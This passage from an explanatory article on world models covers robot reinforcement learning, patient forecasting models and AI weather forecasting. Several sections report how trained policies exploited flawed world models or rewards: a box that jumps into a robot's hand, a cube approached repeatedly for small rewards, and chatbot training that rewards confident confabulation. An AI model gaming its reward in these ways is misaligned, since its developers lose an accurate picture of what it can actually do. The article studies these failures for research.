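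*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to policies for real robots. Deciding how cautious to be is difficult. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a strict limit on which predictions to use discards helpful experience, while a loose one admits states that the model can't predict.

### Failures that occur even in a perfect model

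If a model's errors cause these failures, a perfect model should prevent them. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator that had produced the recordings and changing nothing else. Since a perfect model has no uncertainty, every uncertainty penalty drops to zero, and the methods that rely on one become the same procedure.

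On one set of recordings of a two-legged robot, a leading method's score fell from 87.7 to 7.2. Scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine sets, and changed by less than three points on two.

The short rollouts caused this. Many reinforcement learning programs judge a state by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. Suppose every rollout lasts five steps and a certain state is at least five steps from any recorded one. The program can reach this state only at the end of a rollout, so it uses the state's estimated value to judge earlier states but never tries an action there. If the estimate is too high, nothing corrects it. The policy then learns to head for the overrated state, and the overestimate spreads to the states that lead to it.

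Sims and colleagues found that the rewards predicted by the learned models in this benchmark stayed below ten and were no larger than the true ones. They would have had to be around a hundred million to explain the inflated value estimates. In a simpler test with a point moving on a flat surface, supplying the correct values for 0.4% of the states was enough to solve the problem.

A policy can therefore do well in training and fail in reality without having exploited the model. To find out whether it did, researchers have to compare the predicted states and rewards with the real ones. The Doom agent did exploit its model, because Ha and Schmidhuber ranked controllers by their survival time over whole games, without estimating the value of any state, and the monsters in the model did fail to fire.

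The finding also changes the explanation for why uncertainty penalties work. Uncertainty is usually higher far from the recordings, where the overrated states also tend to be, so a penalty can discourage the policy from going there even if the model is accurate. Sims and colleagues conclude that this is mainly why the penalties worked on this benchmark. Their own remedy keeps several estimates of each state's value and uses the lowest, and it worked with both learned and perfect models. They add that the benchmark's learned models are highly accurate, and that model errors may matter more elsewhere. Models that predict a robot's camera images are a likely example.

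### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Their main world model has 1.4 billion parameters and predicts what the robot's camera will show. They trained it on 16.5 hours of recordings of a person operating the robot without a fixed task. The policy then learned entirely inside the model, with no demonstrations to imitate. A separate network supplied the reward by estimating whether each predicted frame looked like part of a successful demonstration.

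Early policies got the reward in two ways without grasping anything. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into it. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it as if pulled. Both ended with an image of a box in a hand, and the reward network could not detect that the event was impossible.

The researchers used these policies to find the model's weak points. They ran the policies on the real robot, where the box did not move, and recorded what happened. They then retrained the model on the old and new recordings and trained the policy again. Seven such rounds added 4.4 hours of data. In their before-and-after examples, the box no longer jumps or slides in the retrained model.

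The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations did so in 7, so the trial is too small to show which approach is better. But a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded only once despite using the same retrained model and the same reward, so a model that is good enough for one training method can evidently be inadequate for another.

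In a related task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. With short training episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, because each approach earned a small reward. A perfect world model wouldn't have prevented this, because the policy exploited the reward rather than errors in the dynamics model.

Amigo and colleagues also trained policies using only a smaller world model that needs less compute. These policies failed every real attempt on all three of the study's tasks. On recordings of the humanoid, the spread among the smaller model's predictions was only 28% of its error, compared with 67% for the large model, so an uncertainty penalty based on that spread would have been far too weak.

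Patching a model this way works only if someone can carry out the policy that exploits its errors without causing serious harm. A robot that reaches for a box and misses does little damage, but a hospital could not give patients the treatments that a faulty model overrates to find out where the model is wrong.

### False successes in robot training

Other teams start with a robot policy that already works some of the time and use a world model to improve it. The policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A second network classifies whether the video predicted by the world model shows the robot completing the task. If the video shows a successful grasp that would have failed in reality, training rewards the movements that led to it.

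In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed the effect during training, when the policy's success rate kept rising inside the model but lagged behind outside it. Most of their tests used the simulated benchmark LIBERO, so "outside" here means in LIBERO's physics simulator.

They added two remedies. First, they started some rollouts just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so that the model had fewer steps in which to go wrong. Second, they paused training partway through, collected 1,000 new attempts by the improved policy for each set of tasks, and retrained the world model on them. After retraining, the policy's success rate inside the model followed its rate outside the model more closely.

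*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left the world model unchanged and reduced the reward for suspicious predictions. It trained a network to give each eight-frame stretch of predicted video a hallucination score *H*, from 0 to 1, and multiplied the reward by 1 − α*H*, with α set to 0.3 in the main comparison.

The table gives success rates in the simulator with and without each remedy. Spatial, Object and Goal are three of LIBERO's sets of tasks.

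| Study | Remedy | Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Retraining on the improved policy's attempts | Spatial and Object | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Starting rollouts near likely failures | Spatial and Object | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Reducing the reward for suspicious video | Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Reducing the reward for suspicious video | Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
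| Chen and colleagues | Reducing the reward for suspicious video | Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

In the retraining comparison, both versions of the world model learned from 2,500 attempts for each set of tasks. The version without the remedy used only the original policy's attempts, so the five-point gain came from changing which policy supplied the data. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy had raised success by just 1.7 points.

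The remedies matter less than descriptions of the problem might suggest. The policy succeeded 50.0% of the time on the same Spatial and Object tasks before any training in the world model, and 77.5% of the time after training without the retraining step. False successes therefore slowed the policy's improvement but didn't prevent it. No version in that comparison omitted both remedies, so omitting both could have a larger effect than omitting either one.

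The formula for the reduced reward may partly explain its mixed results. With α at 0.3, a false success with the worst possible hallucination score still receives 70% of the full reward, while a correctly predicted failure receives nothing, so training continues to favour the false success. Subtracting a penalty, as Yu and colleagues do, can reverse such a preference if the penalty is large enough. Raising α to 1, which cancels the reward for the worst predictions, increased success on the Goal tasks to 66.2%, compared with 64.0% without the reduction. But 0.3 worked best on the other two sets, and the researchers needed results from the simulator to find the best setting for each set.

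A more direct remedy is to make the world model better at predicting failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested models on simulated attempts known to have failed. After further training on the benchmark's official data, a model predicted success for 80% of these attempts. Training on counterfactual failures, which show what happens when the robot acts differently and fails, cut the figure to 30–43%. On a physical robot arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

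A model could achieve that reduction by predicting failure more often, so the study also measured how well the model separated successes from failures. With the same number of failures in training, the gap in predicted value between successes and failures was 0.124 when the training failures were counterfactual and only 0.014 when they were new failures from the policy's own attempts. This suggests that patching with a policy's own failures, as Amigo and colleagues did, may not be the most efficient use of robot time, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

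### Policies that worked on real robots

Many policies trained inside a model work, which is the best argument for training them there. Jiang and colleagues tested their policies on two real robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 attempts per task. On the more precise arm, the average success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. On the other, which has noisier sensing and control, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. An earlier method that trains in a world model without their remedies reached 64.5% and 18.9%, but it also used a different world model, so the remedies may not account for the whole difference.

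World models can also make better use of scarce data. Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, Jiang and colleagues started from a policy with a 40.5% success rate and allowed each method 2,500 attempts in the simulator per set. Reinforcement learning directly on those attempts raised the rate to 44.6%. Using them to train a world model, and then training the policy inside it, raised the rate to 69.5%. The world model helped despite its errors because the policy could practise in it far more often than in the simulator.

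*HaWMPO* provides weaker evidence from real robots. On two tasks with a humanoid, the policy trained with reduced rewards succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts. A policy trained without the reduction succeeded in 29, and the policy before training succeeded in 27. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) reports the most careful comparison, between a policy trained in an original world model and one trained in a version repaired with simulated examples of different actions taken from the same starting state. Each policy got 50 real attempts in each of four scenes, with the same object positions for both, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. The success rate rose from 46.0% with the original model to 76.5% with the repaired one. In a scene that required two steps with a cup and a banana, it rose from 14% to 62%.

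A policy trained in a repaired model can work well on a real robot, but a policy trained the same way in the unrepaired model failed more than half the time. The researchers could measure this difference because they could run 400 harmless trials.

### The same selection in language models

Developers of chatbots often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. In the same way, this selects for answers that the reward model scores too highly. If the people who supplied the preferences could not check a schoolteacher's birthday and preferred a confident date to "I don't know", training would favour confabulation, much as it favours false grasps in a robot's world model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions,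 and concludes that large pretrained models have not removed the problem and can make it worse. Chen and colleagues penalise their robot policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour, a precaution also common in training language models. The reward model grades the same words that the user will read, so only the grade can be wrong, whereas a robot policy can score well either because the grade is wrong, as PPO did with the cube, or because the predicted future would never happen, as the humanoid did with the box.

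## Patient forecasts tested on past records

Hospitals cannot try treatments on patients as freely as a robotics team can run policies on a robot arm, so researchers test patient models mainly on records of past care. Those records can show whether a forecast came true, but they show much less about what would have happened under a different treatment.

### How a medical history becomes a sequence

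Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories. Their model, Delphi-2M, has 2.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Most of its tokens are diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. A person's history pairs each code with the person's age in days at the first diagnosis. The model also takes tokens for sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol as input, but does not predict them. Healthy people can go decades without a diagnosis, so the researchers inserted "no event" tokens at random, about one every five years, to let the predicted risks change with age.

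A language model only has to predict which token comes next, whereas Delphi-2M also has to predict when. It gives a daily rate for each disease. Suppose only two diseases existed, and the model gave a rate of 0.0003 for diabetes and 0.0001 for gout. Diabetes would have a 75% probability of coming first, and the average wait for either disease would be 2,500 days. To produce a rollout, the software draws a random waiting time for every disease, keeps the shortest, adds that disease to the patient's history at the new age, and runs the model again.

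Hospital models use more detailed data. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on intensive-care records converted into tokens. A potassium test becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile of the usual range of values in which the result falls. Other tokens represent drug orders, ventilator settings and the time between events.

Lyu and colleagues forecast a patient's risk by sampling 50 futures from the same starting point. If 10 of them include ventilation within 24 hours, the predicted risk is 20%. A single sampled future is much like a confabulation. It is specific and plausible, mostly wrong in its details, and different on the next draw. The forecast is the frequency of an event across many draws, and researchers can compare it with what happened to real patients.

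### How well Delphi-2M predicts disease

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. They measured its accuracy mainly by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to someone who goes on to develop a disease than to someone of the same sex and similar age who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The average AUC across diseases was about 0.76 for participants kept out of training, and 97% of diagnoses scored above 0.5. Some of these predictions were easy, because one diagnosis often follows another within weeks as doctors refine their opinion. When the model could use only information from at least ten years before the diagnosis, the average fell to 0.70.

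In a stricter test, the researchers gave the model all records up to a fixed date, skipped a year, and compared its predictions with the following year's diagnoses. The average AUC was 0.69 in UK Biobank and 0.67 for 1.93 million people in Denmark, where the model was used without retraining. The drop was small even though the Danish records lacked data on body mass, smoking and alcohol. Both averages are still modest, and the model did much better on some diseases than on others.

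The predicted rates also closely matched the observed number of cases within five-year age bands, so the model was well calibrated for groups. Its predictions for individuals were much less accurate. The researchers sampled one future from age 60 for each of more than 63,000 people. In the first year, 17% of the sampled diagnoses were correct, and 20 years later fewer than 14% were. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time. After two decades, a person's medical history therefore adds little to a forecast of which diseases they will develop, although the sampled futures still reproduced the overall disease rates at ages 70 to 75.

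Delphi-2M roughly matched the risk scores that doctors use for heart disease and dementia. For diabetes, it did worse than HbA1c, a single blood test that was not among its inputs.

The paper also reports several biases. UK Biobank recruited living volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, and this gap affects the model's mortality estimates. Participants are also wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population.

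Missing records cause a less obvious bias. The diagnoses came from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the participants, but not every source was available for everyone, and Delphi-2M learned to infer which sources a person had. For people who already had another hospital record, it predicted diseases that appear only in hospital records at ten times the rate it did for people without one, and septicaemia, a dangerous reaction to infection, at eight times the rate. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part is an artefact of the missing records. Linking a healthy person's old hospital file to the dataset could therefore raise their predicted risk even if their health had not changed. A calibration test within UK Biobank would not expose this bias, because the test data have the same gaps.

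### Larger models of hospital records

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software. The model has 4.3 billion parameters and learned from a database covering more than 300 million patients. To predict death, the researchers generated 60 timelines per patient and counted how many contained a death within the chosen period. The AUC ranged from 0.821 to 0.942 across hospice, hospital and outpatient care. The AUC for readmission within 30 days was 0.799, compared with 0.719 for a conventional model trained for that one task. Most of the researchers work for Epic, and they say hospitals still need to check the model's calibration locally and evaluate its usefulness prospectively.

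Lyu and colleagues used far fewer patients, 127,332 from one health system in Massachusetts, but compared their model, TWICE, with stronger alternatives. They trained 144 configurations of conventional models on 19 prediction tasks and kept the best, which reached an average AUC of 0.834. TWICE reached 0.836 without training on any of the tasks. It was better at predicting events such as the start of ventilation but worse at predicting death. Its predicted probabilities were also further from the observed frequencies, with an average gap of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the conventional model.

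Both models were less accurate on patients from other hospitals. On the 17 tasks that the researchers could score at every site, TWICE's AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.737 in a database from another Boston hospital and to 0.763 in one from hospitals across the United States. The conventional model's AUC fell by about as much in the first database and by more in the second, so the drop probably comes more from differences between the databases than from simulating futures.

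Simulating timelines introduces its own error because the software stops each future after a set number of tokens. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, 41% of TWICE's futures stopped before reaching an ending. The finished futures belong disproportionately to patients who die or go home soon, so counting only finished futures can distort the estimated risk of death. In a version of the model with a shorter memory, the short limit made predicted deaths 8% too frequent, and doubling the limit removed the excess. Nagarathnam and colleagues extend unfinished timelines several times, then discard any that remain incomplete. They list completion rates among the things others should check.

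*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Epic's model, presents these timelines as a form of interpretability because a clinician can read the events that lead up to a predicted outcome. This is an advantage over a grid of internal numbers and gives some support to the "auditable" part of Nabla's promise. But a timeline shows only the order in which the model expects events to appear, not that one event causes another.

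### Language models as patient simulators

General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so researchers have also used them to simulate patients. In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works over a whole hospital stay. They prepared 110,513 stays from a public database, set aside 579 for testing, and trained language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on the rest.

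At each step, the simulator receives the doctors' real orders. If an order is for a test, the simulator must produce the result. If it is for a drug or a procedure, the software adds it to the history, where it can influence later results. The researchers ran each simulator both in next-step prediction, where the history contained the patient's true earlier results, and in full-trajectory prediction, where it contained the simulator's own earlier predictions.

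The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task, with the largest EHRWorld model. The last two rows give F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false findings and equal 1 for a perfect simulator.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, next step | GPT-5.2, full stay | EHRWorld, next step | EHRWorld, full stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of numerical results within 25% of the truth | 0.789 | 0.674 | 0.806 | 0.716 |
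| Whether a result is normal or abnormal | 0.741 | 0.627 | 0.784 | 0.667 |
| Results in words, such as bacterial cultures | 0.620 | 0.553 | 0.928 | 0.913 |

Both models become less accurate when they predict from their own earlier outputs, as expected from the rollout bound. Averaged over the three measures, GPT-5.2 keeps 86% of its next-step score over a full stay. Mu and colleagues report 92.6% for EHRWorld, but their published averages give 91%.

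Most of that advantage comes from results reported in words. EHRWorld keeps 89% of its score on numerical results and GPT-5.2 keeps 85%, and the two are almost equal on normal or abnormal status. Training on clinical records improved the predictions at every step but did much less to stop them drifting. It raised the full-stay score of the largest EHRWorld's base model from 0.285 to 0.913 for results in words, but raised the model's share of accurate numbers only from 0.659 to 0.716. Part of the larger gain may come from learning how one hospital words its reports, which an untrained model could not guess.

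Model size made little difference without such training. Two general models from the same family, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, predicted 64.5% and 64.7% of numerical results to within 25% of the true value.

The test was also easier than forecasting at the bedside. Every simulator received the patient's diagnoses, and the reasoning behind them, from the summary doctors write at discharge, so it started with information nobody had on the first day of the stay. Because the test used only the real orders, it could not show whether the simulators would predict a believable result for a different drug. Mu and colleagues leave the comparison of treatments to future work.

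### Why an accurate forecast can give the wrong answer to "what if"

*Medical world models*, a review by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), applies the usual definition of a world model to patients, with treatments among the actions. Hospital records contain only the actions that doctors chose, for patients they had reasons to treat.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a drug to most of the severe patients and few of the mild ones.

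| Patients | Died with treatment | Died without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 100 mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. Yet 33% of all treated patients die, compared with 20% of untreated patients, because most of those who got the drug were already severely ill. A model with no information about severity will learn that the drug is associated with a higher death rate.

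The model's answer is correct as a forecast. If doctors keep prescribing as they do now, about 33 of the next 100 treated patients will die, and a calibration test will confirm it. The answer is wrong only when it is used to decide whether the next patient should take the drug.

If the records include severity, a statistician can correct the comparison by adjustment. This means calculating the death rate within each group and then averaging the groups in the proportions in which they occur among all patients. Half of these patients are severe, so the estimates are

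if everyone were treated: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

if nobody were treated: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

The adjusted estimate is that the drug prevents 12.5 deaths per 100 patients. The calculation also needs both treated and untreated patients of each kind. If the doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, any figure for severe patients without the drug would be a guess, because the records would contain none.

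Adjustment fails if the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and never recorded it. More data would not help, because a million patients treated in the same way would give the same 33% and 20%. Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough either. If the records contain a blood test that classifies severity correctly in 80% of patients, whether or not they were treated, adjusting for its result gives death rates of about 30% with the drug and 24% without it. The gap narrows from 13 points to 6, but the drug still appears to increase deaths.

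### Glucose models that learned the wrong effect of insulin

In LeCun's example, a planner that controls a patient's blood glucose needs a model that correctly predicts the effect of insulin. Insulin lowers glucose, but people with type 1 diabetes usually inject it with meals, which raise glucose, and take larger doses with larger meals.

In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained two similar neural networks on six weeks of data from one patient. One had an extra first layer designed to help it separate the effects of insulin and food. Their typical errors in forecasting glucose half an hour ahead were almost identical, at 21.7 mg/dl with the layer and 21.4 without it, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the plain network.

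The plain network had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose. The researchers connected both networks to a program that tries out several corrective doses and recommends the one with the best predicted result. They then replayed five periods after meals in a simulator fitted to the patient's data. With the plain network, the program never recommended a corrective dose, and glucose stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the other network with half-hour predictions. The error led only to missed doses here, but it could also lead the program to recommend insulin for someone whose glucose was already dangerously low.

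Newer networks have the same problem. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tested forecasting models with a simulator of people with diabetes. The simulator can replay the same hours with the same meals but a different amount of insulin, which supplies the counterfactual outcome that real records lack. When the background supply of insulin changed, several models predicted the wrong direction of change in more than 90% of cases. Some models predicted the effect of single doses better but still often chose doses that carried a higher risk in the simulator.

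The training data probably explain this. An automatic pump delivered more insulin when glucose was high or rising. The forecasting models received the insulin plan for the coming hours as an input, so during training a large planned supply signaled that glucose would soon be high. This makes the plan useful for forecasting, but it teaches the models that insulin raises glucose, when it actually lowers it.

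*A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (Wang, 2026) reports an even larger reversal in a model of how patients respond to drug advertising. From the first four weeks of a campaign, the model predicted 691 new prescriptions by the end of the year among patients in the test group, and the actual number was 711. Wang then used the model to predict what would happen if all further advertising stopped. The predicted share of patients who would visit a relevant specialist rose from 31% to 89%.

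The advertising records end when a patient takes the step the campaign is aiming for, so in the data, a lack of further advertisements often means that the patient is about to take that step. The same pattern may have made the prescription forecast look more accurate than it was, because the model received the real record of later advertising as an input. A second model of a different type made the same mistake, predicting 63% without advertising, so the error comes mainly from the data.

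### Treatments written into an intensive-care record

Lyu and colleagues did the most careful check of treatment effects in a patient model. They started from a moment in a real record, such as a high potassium reading, and sampled futures without any of the tested drugs. They then added an order for one drug to the record, sampled again with the same random draws, and measured how the predicted risks changed.

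A model could appear to pass such a test by learning which patients receive a drug, so the researchers chose several controls in advance. One was pantoprazole, which protects the stomach and should not affect potassium, glucose or blood pressure within hours. It barely changed the forecasts, so the model was not treating every drug order as a sign of illness.

The model also predicted side effects correctly. Insulin raised the predicted chance of low glucose within six hours by 3.1 percentage points, while none of the other drugs tested in that situation raised it by more than 0.6. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so confounding distorts estimates of side effects less than estimates of intended effects.

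The model failed on the treatments' intended effects. Insulin, which moves potassium out of the blood, raised by 1.8 points the predicted chance that the next potassium reading would be below a set limit. But potassium chloride, which adds potassium, also raised that chance, by 1.3 points. The researchers compared a right treatment with an opposite one in four situations, and the opposite treatment never made the predicted problem worse. Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, slightly lowered the predicted chance of an adequate pressure.

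Doctors' unrecorded judgement could produce such results. For instance, a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high potassium reading. A doctor who orders potassium despite a high reading probably has reason to disbelieve it, so the next reading is likely to be lower whatever the patient receives. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is low and not recovering, so low readings tend to follow the drug.

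A better network would probably not fix this error. Lyu and colleagues fitted a conventional model to the same records, and its error was larger. After norepinephrine, it lowered the predicted chance of adequate blood pressure by 14.7 points, while TWICE lowered it by 1.4.

They also imitated two randomised trials. In RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for Covid-19, the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. TWICE predicted a 5% reduction, with a margin of error that included no effect. In ROSE, a muscle relaxant did not change mortality, and TWICE also predicted no change. But in both imitations, each drug the researchers added to the record changed the predicted risk of death by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the match with ROSE may only mean that the model hardly responds to single orders. The imitations also differed from the trials in several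 ways, including how long they followed patients.

How a researcher writes down a treatment can also change the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 945,707 hours of intensive care in *Intervention Granularity Matters* and found that many treatment details appear only as part of a larger bundle. For example, twenty dialysis machine settings appear only in hours with dialysis. Adding one of these settings to the record of a patient not on dialysis describes a situation absent from the model's training data.

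A later test used Clin-JEPA, a patient model that predicts an internal state in the way LeCun recommends. At 1,019 moments when doctors had started a patient on a ventilator, the description of the ventilation was replaced with either a single setting or the full set of settings from a similar patient. The full set moved the predicted state further than any single setting did. In the comparison for oxygen, the average movement was 4.9% of the size of the state with the full set and 3.1% with the oxygen setting alone. Editing one setting at a time may therefore make a model seem less sensitive to treatment than it is.

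Wang and colleagues point out that a larger response does not show the prediction is right. They measured only how far the state moved, not whether the predicted patient got better or worse.

### How much evidence there is

For *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 records. Only 14 studies met their strict definition, which required a test of a learned model of how a patient or a medical environment changes over time. Studies that predicted a single outcome did not qualify. They conclude that most current work is retrospective, limited to one task, or at a stage before clinical use.

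The number depends on the definition, and the authors do not call their work a systematic review. They found most of the 300 sources they discuss through targeted searches rather than the screening. Their main recommendation does not depend on the count. They treat forecasting, simulating a treatment, comparing treatments and planning as separate abilities, and ask for stronger evidence at each stage, up to prospective studies in several hospitals. By that standard, the results of Delphi-2M and Curiosity support claims about forecasting, but neither paper shows that its model can choose a treatment. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating Delphi-2M's associations as causes that doctors could act on to change a patient's future.

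### How a wrong treatment effect differs from a false birthday

When a language model invents a schoolteacher's birthday, asking again often produces a different date. A wrong treatment effect is systematic, so repeating the forecast does not remove it. In TWICE, the 95% interval for the effect of potassium chloride was 0.6 to 2.2 points, all on the wrong side of zero, and sampling more futures would narrow that interval around the wrong answer.

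A patient's record covers only the treatment the patient received, so a model's wrong estimate of a treatment effect contradicts nothing in it. When a language model gives a false birthday, the error contradicts a document such as a birth certificate. Even if a language model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai on every attempt, anyone with a map can refute it.

The model also makes the same mistake for every similar patient. In the invented example, a hospital that followed the model would withhold a useful drug from all 200 people, and the death rate would rise from 26.5% under the doctors' own choices to 35%. Lyu and colleagues could recognise their model's error because pharmacologists already know what potassium chloride does. When a treatment's effect is unknown, researchers cannot make this check, and they have to run an experiment on patients or rely on assumptions that the records cannot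 confirm.

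## Forecasting models in daily use: weather services and hospitals

Daily use tests a model on outcomes that nobody knows yet, so researchers can't repeat the test until the model does well, as they can with past records. Weather services and hospitals both use learned forecasts every day, with very different results. Weather forecasting is the strongest case for trusting learned dynamics models.

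### A weather model that restarts every six hours

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has 35 member and cooperating countries, has run a learned model, the AIFS, since 25 February 2025. It runs beside the older IFS, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The AIFS moves the state of the atmosphere forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of 40 steps (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*). ECMWF trained the AIFS on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2022, and then on its own records of the starting states for its forecasts. The first version gives one deterministic forecast. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather.

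*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the AIFS's errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based model. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, a gain of half a day to a day in lead time, so at best its forecast for day five is as good as the physics-based model's for day four. The physics-based model was a strong baseline, since a recent upgrade had given its ensemble the largest improvement in upper-air scores since 2011. But the AIFS uses a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the physics-based model as indispensable for fine detail.

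The errors in each AIFS forecast still grow with time, as in any rollout, but they do not carry over into the next forecast. Every six hours, the model gets a new starting state (ECMWF, 2025), which combines an earlier short forecast from the physics-based model with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. The AIFS therefore never starts from its own old predictions.

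ECMWF also scores its forecasts continually and publishes the results. It can check a five-day forecast five days later, so a common fault soon becomes visible.

Scoring soon exposed one such fault in forecasts of tropical cyclones. The AIFS predicts their paths better than the physics-based model does, but it makes the storms too weak. The hurricane specialist Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the AIFS's 2025 forecasts of storm strength were worse than a guess based on how past storms usually behaved. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size when applied to the 2025 storms. So far it corrects only the single forecast, not the ensemble that professional forecasters prefer.

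By early September 2026, the five-day errors of Google DeepMind's model in predicting the paths of that season's storms were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center. The model roughly matched the official forecasts on storm strength. Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. The European and American physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day late.

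A larger comparison shows the same mix of strengths and weaknesses. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where a cyclone went. A DeepMind model called FGN beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately but, like the AIFS, underestimated their speed. The test included only cyclones that formed, so it could not measure false alarms.

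### Storms missing from the training data

Most weather resembles weather in a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather that does not, by removing the strongest cyclones from its training data. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

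For comparison, they trained another version after deleting the same number of samples at random but keeping the strong storms. This version forecast the test storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, that version predicted that the storm would weaken.

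In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Every forecast from the model trained without strong storms began with Lee weakening, and none had it reaching Category 5 within five days. Running many forecasts gave no warning because they all had the same error. Of the 5,100 forecasts for the 20 storms, a few reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

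The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and on the paths of cyclones, so a weather service would not have learned from the usual scores that one of them could not predict the most dangerous storms. As with the misread maze, the model filled a gap in its data with something familiar.

Sun and colleagues also found that a gap in the training data matters less if similar events remain elsewhere in the data. When they deleted strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model predicted that all the test storms in that ocean would intensify, many to below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as a model trained on the full dataset. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, because a different physical process drives them.

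This may explain some of the learned models' successes with rare events. The AIFS predicted heavy snow on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 four days ahead, although snow that heavy falls there about once a century. Pinnington and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned some atmospheric physics. But snow is common elsewhere, so the model may have transferred what it learned in other regions, as FourCastNet did between oceans.

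### Record-breaking heat

Forecasts of extreme heat can be tested on many more events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for temperatures and winds beyond anything recorded at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, though one heatwave can produce many of these across neighbouring places and times.

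In a comparison of ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast with three leading learned models, most of the learned models were more accurate for average weather, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were capped near the old record.

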